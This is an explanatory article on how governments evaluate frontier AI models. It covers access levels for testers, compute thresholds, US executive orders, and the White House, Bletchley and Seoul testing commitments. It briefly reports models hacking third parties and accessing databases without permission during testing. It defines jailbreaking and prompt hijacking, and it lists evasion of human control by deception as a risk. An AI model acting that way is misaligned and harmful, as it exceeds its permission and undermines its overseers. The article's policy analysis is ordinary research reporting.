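# Government evaluation regimes for frontier and dual-use AI models

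## What it means for a government to evaluate an AI model

A government evaluation of an AI model tries to find out what the model can do and whether the protections around it work. Governments began doing this in earnest in 2023. Some run the tests themselves, some require the developer to run them and share the results, and some have so far only asked for cooperation. They are concerned with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and software and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A developer makes such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

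A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, which makes the concept hard to write into law.

### Why governments call these models dual-use

The word "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) compares advanced models to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states. The comparison works because the same ability can serve both purposes. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the people who will repair it can also find that flaw for an extortionist. The comparison works less well in that a model's developer,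 unlike a laser's maker, learns much of what the product can do by testing it after training.

Governments worry mainly about cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, meaning a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers similar risks. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), lists expert-level help with such weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

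Some of this has already happened. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing. Those cases fall between the cyber and loss-of-control concerns, since the damage came from the developers' own tests and involved no outside criminal.

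### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, a tester might give the model an ordinary employee's password on a simulated company network and record how often it reaches the server that holds customer data.

A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around a model prevent misuse. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, ran such tests on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. (CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and news reports in November 2026 called it CAISSI.) According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the results indicated that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak and to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers when it would otherwise refuse. Hijacking means planting instructions in material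 the model reads, such as an email, so that the model does what the attacker wants.

To test a model's safeguards, evaluators want the exact version customers will get, but to test its capabilities they want the refusals switched off. Otherwise, a model that refuses to write an attack scores much like one that cannot write it.

Red-teaming, which serves both purposes, means having people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, as a "red team" plays the enemy in a military exercise. Pre-deployment testing is any testing done before the developer releases the model to customers or the public, while the developer can still fix problems or hold the model back.

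### How much the tester gets to see

The tester's access to a model limits what an evaluation can find. At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the public interface after release, like any other customer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies several problems with this. The product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, usage limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result, and any dangerous capability the tester finds is already available to the public.

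The next step is early access to a version without safeguards, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which helps them tell a real failure from a refusal or a low-effort attempt. Charnock and colleagues still class all this as black-box access, because the tester only sends text and reads the model's output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, which makes measurements less noisy.

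White-box access means full access to a model, including its weights and the ability to train it further. A tester can then check whether a little extra training removes the model's refusals, as a thief would try to do with stolen weights. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

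A tester may also get training data, source code, logs and company records, with or without the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access. It lets a tester check the developer's claims about a model as well as the model itself. According to the same paper, the developer still decides in practice how much outsiders see, which is often no more than black-box access.

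How long evaluators have with a model also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other outside assessments run to more than 20 working days. A short evaluation period favours ready-made tests over ones designed for the specific model. The main danger of limited access is a false negative, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

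Giving evaluators more access has drawbacks. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out a model's size from its word probabilities, or misuse a helpful-only version in a real attack, and company staff must spend time supervising evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and similar measures. They would match access to the stakes, allowing simple querying for a minor update and full access to the model's internals when a release decision depends on the result. They rely on practice in other industries, and there is little experience so far of giving outsiders access to a frontier model's weights.

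### Five things a government can demand

People who call for "mandatory evaluation" can mean quite different things by it. A government can demand any of the following:

1. That the developer test its model. The European Union's AI Act has such a duty for the most capable general-purpose models.
2. That the developer report the results, to officials or to the public. Breaking California's publication and reporting rules can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden.
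3. That the developer give government testers access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this with the US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, for major new models both before and after release.
4. That the developer wait. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary review in which agencies get 30 days to examine a model before its developer passes it to "trusted partners", organisations that may use it ahead of general release.
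5. That the developer withhold or withdraw the model. In June 2026, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, two of the most capable American models went dark worldwide for 18 days because of the US government.

Each of these can be legally required or voluntary, and one does not imply the others. A law can require testing and reporting without giving officials access to the model. Government testers can have extensive access under a voluntary agreement but no power to act on what they find. A waiting period gives agencies time to warn the operators of power grids or banks, but it amounts to licensing only if someone can refuse approval at the end. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 stops short of formal licensing and that its coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

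A few governments hold most of these powers. The European Commission (2025) states in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models that, from August 2026, it can request information, evaluate models itself, require measures such as recalling a model from the market, and impose fines.

### Compute thresholds

Every evaluation requirement needs a rule about which models it covers. Lawmakers can't easily select models by how dangerous they are, because the evaluation is supposed to discover that. They have therefore often used a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The two most common thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times higher.

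For a large language model of the standard type, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut text before training. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. The formula assumes that every parameter is active for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so using their total parameter count overestimates the computation.

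Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above a threshold of 10²⁵ but only a little over a third of 10²⁶, so the model would trigger duties under a law that uses the lower threshold but not under one that uses the higher. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true amount, and an error of that size would not move this model across either threshold.

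A second way to get the number is to multiply the chip count by the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and an achieved share of half. At that rate, the example would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for six weeks. An official who has both estimates can check one against the other.

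*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, makes the case for using training compute as a trigger. Models trained with more compute have been more capable, at least on average. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and knows it before release. Outsiders such as cloud providers could verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. The study calls compute the best proxy available before deployment, and no other measure it considered did as well on these points.

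A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction a year. An ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end, so the threshold can miss some dangerous models. It can also catch too many models as developers use more compute. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which pushes more and more unremarkable models over the threshold.

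A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run of its own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four methods from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers. The last method needs no extra training. A model that makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons about it for longer, might do with 10²⁴ FLOP of training what would otherwise take 10²⁶, and the thresholds Ansari surveyed do not count compute spent this way. A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), adds distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total.

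Compute also doesn't measure safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the DeepSeek models that did so badly in CAISI's tests fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

How much this matters in practice was hard to judge while developers kept their training compute secret. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed some figures on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had reportedly taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic had backed 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

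Others have argued that 10²⁵ is too low. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden small developers because it is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ he associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). McCandlish's figures suggest that 10²⁷ is a poor guide to at least one leading developer. The concern about cost is more serious, but applying the rule only to large developers would address much of it.

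Most of these disagreements stem from different views of what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the few largest projects has to rise as budgets grow, while one meant to catch every model above a given level of ability has to fall as methods improve. Ansari's position, that compute is useful as a first screen but insufficient alone, seems right on this evidence. In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also assess a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Executive Order 14409 instead relies on classified tests of cyber ability, which has the drawback that someone has to test a model to learn whether it is covered.

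### The ten cases

In order of their starting dates, the ten cases are:

- July 2023 to May 2024: company promises to allow testing, made at the White House, Bletchley Park and Seoul
- August 2023: China's security assessments before public release
- October 2023: US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025
- November 2023: the UK AI Security Institute
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models from August 2025
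- August 2024: CAISI's first testing agreements with developers
- 2025 and 2026: bills in the US Congress that would require government testing
- January 2026: the first laws that make developers report their own tests take effect, in California and South Korea, with New York's to follow
- 2 June 2026: US Executive Order 14409
- June 2026: the US export-control order against Anthropic's models

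## The 2023 US order: Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing law allows it, so Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

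The reporting duties were a small part of the order. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, put its length at just under 20,000 words and counted 136 tasks for agencies, including 17 reports and 11 proposed regulations. Many of the tasks dealt with other subjects, such as health care, employment and the government's own use of AI.

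### Which models the order covered

Under section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model with all of these features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally learned by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, without people labelling examples.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
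- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control by deception or concealment. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. That seems right, since jailbreaking or theft of the weights can defeat them.

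Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models had to be reported. Until it did, the order applied the reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, probably because biological models are usually far smaller than chatbots. By the formula given earlier, a biological model with 5 billion parameters would pass 10²³ operations after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. It would fall short of the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition, but the interim conditions seem to have covered it anyway because they applied to "any model" above the threshold.

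### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The duty fell on companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to develop them, and it was to continue indefinitely. Companies had to report on:

1. **Training.** They had to describe current and planned work on these models, along with the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
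2. **Weights.** They had to say who owned and held the weights of each model, and how they protected them.
3. **Red-team results.** They had to report how each model performed in relevant tests and what they had done in response, such as adding safeguards.

The tests were eventually to follow guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done in four areas: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

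This was a duty to report tests, so in the interim period a company that had run none in those areas had no results to hand over. Twenty state attorneys general, in a February 2024 letter that Chilson quotes, read the order as also requiring companies to conduct tests based on federal regulations. The reference to NIST guidance gives that reading some support, but the order told Commerce to require "information, reports, or records".

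Either way, the company reported on its own tests. Section 4.2 did not give government testers access to a model, require a waiting period before release or let any official block a release. A company with an alarming result had to report it along with any countermeasures, but the order did not then stop it from releasing the model. The order was still stricter than the promises companies had made at the White House in July 2023, because it made reporting compulsory.

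Hardware was covered too. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single datacentre with fast links between the machines. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the peak speed the European Commission uses for them. Running flat out, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in

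10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. At half speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 23 days. A developer with only 20,000 of these chips could do the same work in just under four months, and would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden based this provision on a different law, which governs economic emergencies, and on the emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

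### Who did the work

Within Commerce, the job of collecting reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to defence. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), NIST released a first public draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024.

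The Energy Department had the same 270 days to draw up a plan for its own evaluation tools and test facilities, and was to carry it out as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to cover abilities that models were likely to gain soon. The department was an obvious choice because it is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and private developers can't check a model's answers against nuclear secrets they aren't allowed to see. But the order did not require any company to give the department a model.

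### The reports and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September, BIS wrote that it had collected the required information through the survey, so at least some companies filed reports.

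Little else is known about the companies' reports. The DPA forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, found that Commerce had released no details beyond social-media posts announcing that companies now had to report. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the reports were thorough or whether officials used them. This makes it very hard to judge whether the regime achieved its sole purpose of informing the government.

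The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have made the survey recurring. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to supply anything missing from its answers and seven days to clarify answers that were complete. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

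BIS also settled some details that the order had left open:

- "Training" would include fine-tuning and learning from human feedback as well as the first large run.
- The duties would apply to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.
- A cluster would no longer have to sit in a single datacentre, but the links between its machines would have to be three times as fast as under the order.
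- Biological models would get a separate survey.

BIS added a fourth subject to the three listed in the order, allowing questions about other information related to safety, reliability or national-security concerns. It attributed this addition to section 4.2 as well.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The 10²⁶ threshold exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so it was mainly aimed at the next generation. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is small for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

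*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), a submission from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, as the previous section explained, but a rule that only triggers questions can tolerate more error than one that blocks a release, so the threshold drew more criticism than it deserved. BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

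### The October 2024 memorandum

The government's own testing developed separately, on a voluntary basis. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum, later known as NSM-25, that assigned the work to several agencies. The memorandum made CAISI the main point of contact for developers and the lead for unclassified testing (White House, 2024). CAISI had signed its first agreements with developers two months earlier. The memorandum assigned classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, and classified nuclear tests to the Energy Department.

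The memorandum set its deadlines in days. Counted from the date of signing, the main ones were:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| CAISI | Pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
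| CAISI | Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological testing | 21 July 2025 |
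| CAISI and Energy Department | Send the president separate reports on their findings, then repeat them at least yearly | 21 July 2025 |

CAISI's tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by a model acting on its own, and the automated building of other models with such abilities. Companies could choose whether to take part. If CAISI or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would pass the finding to the developer with any non-binding recommendations for reducing the risk.

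The instructions for nuclear testing were more detailed. The Energy Department was to build facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, with automated evaluations and an interface for human red-teamers. It also had to work out the legal and technical means of moving a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely. Within 30 days of NNSA receiving a model, it had to complete its first evaluations of the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. A model that performs poorly on a subject as supplied may need only a little extra training to do better.

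*DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a Department of Energy statement issued the next day, described the department and NNSA as leading work to understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI. But every deadline in the table fell after 20 January 2025, when a new president took office, so the Biden administration would not be in office to run the testing programme it had designed.

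### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting duty

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War so that industry could meet the country's defence needs. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers. Title III lets it pay for new production capacity. Title VII contains supporting powers, including section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. The order cited the DPA without naming a section, but BIS confirmed in its proposed rule that it was using section 705.

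Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, argued against this before a House subcommittee in March 2024. He said that the DPA exists to get things produced, and that BIS normally uses section 705 to survey an industry so that the government can decide where to expand capacity. He argued that section 4.2 did not expand capacity and might discourage production by burdening the largest models. He also objected that it required confidential documents from companies even if they had no government contracts. Ashley Mehra made a similar argument for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in January 2025.

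Chilson also objected that only Congress can make laws, and that it was still considering dozens of AI bills. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, agreed, saying in the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. Chilson's other objection was that the DPA is an emergency power. Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI.

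In the proposed rule, BIS justified the reporting duties as a survey of a defence industry. It said that makers of aircraft, spy satellites and security software already used AI, and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know, it argued, how many American companies could build such models, and whether it should do anything to encourage them. It needed test results to learn whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and security details to learn whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

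Section 705 supports the government's position. It lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the Act, and it expressly includes studies of industry's capacity to support national defence. The passages that BIS quotes do not require an emergency. Chilson's point about Congress also depends on his reading of the Act, because if section 705 covers these reports, Congress did authorise them. The Institute for Law & AI considered the objections about production and emergencies "legally dubious".

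The same memo did describe the use of section 705 as unusual, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas this reporting duty had no end date. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The memo also cited President George H. W. Bush's 1992 objection to collecting such data from companies in peacetime.

A single survey about who was building these models and how well the developers protected them looks like a fairly ordinary use of the law. The case is weaker for permanent reporting on whether a commercial chatbot helps with biological weapons. BIS could connect that to the defence industry only by pointing to what adversaries might do, and that reasoning would justify questions to almost any industry. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order before a court could settle the matter.

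Supporters of the order also had a practical reason to rely on existing laws, since Congress had passed no new one. Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter*, written with Governing for Impact, recommended considering the DPA as one of several existing powers a president could use to address AI. However, the next president could cancel the reporting duty with a signature.

### The revocation and what survived it

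Trump revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110, on his first day in office through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section gives reasons related to diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation in general, but none specific to AI. However, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, which he called "dangerous" and said held back AI innovation.

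The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to demand reports, along with the interim thresholds, and left the proposed BIS rule without a purpose. It did not automatically undo work that agencies had already finished. Trump's order directed two of his policy councils to review everything done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. CAISI stayed open, and its agreements with developers did not depend on the reporting duty. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also remained in use, since California adopted it in its 2025 law.

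Trump's order left the October 2024 memorandum in place but gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The memorandum then stayed formally in force for more than a year, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it on 5 June 2026. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum "outdated" and criticized its "ideological mandates".

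The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It orders a test range and standard methods for testing AI in national security, and it offers joint red-teaming to willing companies. It contains no counterpart to CAISI's task of testing models before release. Three days earlier, though, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a voluntary review of models' cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in that order resemble those in Biden's.

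Biden's use of the DPA also set a precedent. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, observed that the 2023 order made it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. He also stressed that Hegseth's threat went further than Biden's order, which had used Title VII to ask for information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I to compel a company to provide a service. Republicans had earlier called even the reporting duty an overreach.

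The question came up again that spring, when the Trump administration considered reviewing frontier models before release. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the DPA could not support a compulsory review. In their view, Title VII lets the government look for weak points in the supply chains needed for war and similar emergencies, but not force a company to hand over a model for vetting. They instead proposed a short voluntary testing period at CAISI. The order Trump signed four weeks later also relied on voluntary review, and it expressly ruled out reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

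## Company promises to allow testing: the White House, Bletchley and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, at the Biden administration's request, seven companies made promises about testing at the White House. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 ordered companies to report their tests. That November, companies and governments reached a looser understanding about testing at Bletchley Park in England, and in May 2024 sixteen companies made more detailed promises at a summit in Seoul. No law enforces any of these commitments, and none clearly obliges a company to give a government its model before release.

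### The White House commitments

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The first covers "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Companies promised to red-team every major release in scope, to draw on independent experts, and to pay significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model in scope, including its safety evaluations, but they could leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

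The promise about governments was much weaker. Companies would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which they could do by joining a forum on shared standards, and would engage with governments "as appropriate". The text does not mention letting government testers use a model.

In July the commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leader could have released a dangerous model without breaking any of them. For the September signatories, the White House set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The promises were meant to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Trump's revocation of Executive Order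 14110 did not undo them.

### The Bletchley understanding

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's summary of a meeting on 2 November 2023. It lists ten countries, the European Union, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list.

This statement gave governments a larger role than the White House text had. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their countries, and agreed that these tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Developers were responsible for devising and running their own safety tests. In its announcement, the UK government (2023) described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

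But the wording is noncommittal. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in them. The statement doesn't commit companies to handing over models, and it doesn't specify how long before release they would do so or what should follow from a bad result.

People disagreed almost immediately about what the companies had agreed to. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* said four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the UK's technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

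### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories came from more countries. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed, as did Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI brought the total to 20 in February 2025.

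Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. A company that could not keep the risks below those thresholds would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the three texts, although each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

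The companies also promised internal and external red-teaming, as at the White House, though the text gives less detail about it. They must assess a model before deploying it, but they should consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Those evaluations might come from independent evaluators or from "home governments", meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The commitments therefore give the British institute no special role in evaluating models from a company based in California. Companies must also explain "how, if at all" governments and others take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by disclosing that it uses private red-teamers and keeps governments out of its testing.

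The commitments also allow for their own revision. A company's approach "may evolve", provided that it gives its reasons in public.

### How companies scored

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 White House signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%.

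The companies scored lowest on commitments that would have required them to show outsiders something sensitive. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks. They were also the only ones to show that they shared non-public information with a government, through their agreements with CAISI. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

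These scores could be too low, because companies had promised to publish only some of this information and may have done more in private. They could also be too high. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they make no models that generate either. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

The first test of the Seoul commitments is whether each company published a framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

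Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.)

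Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Published framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

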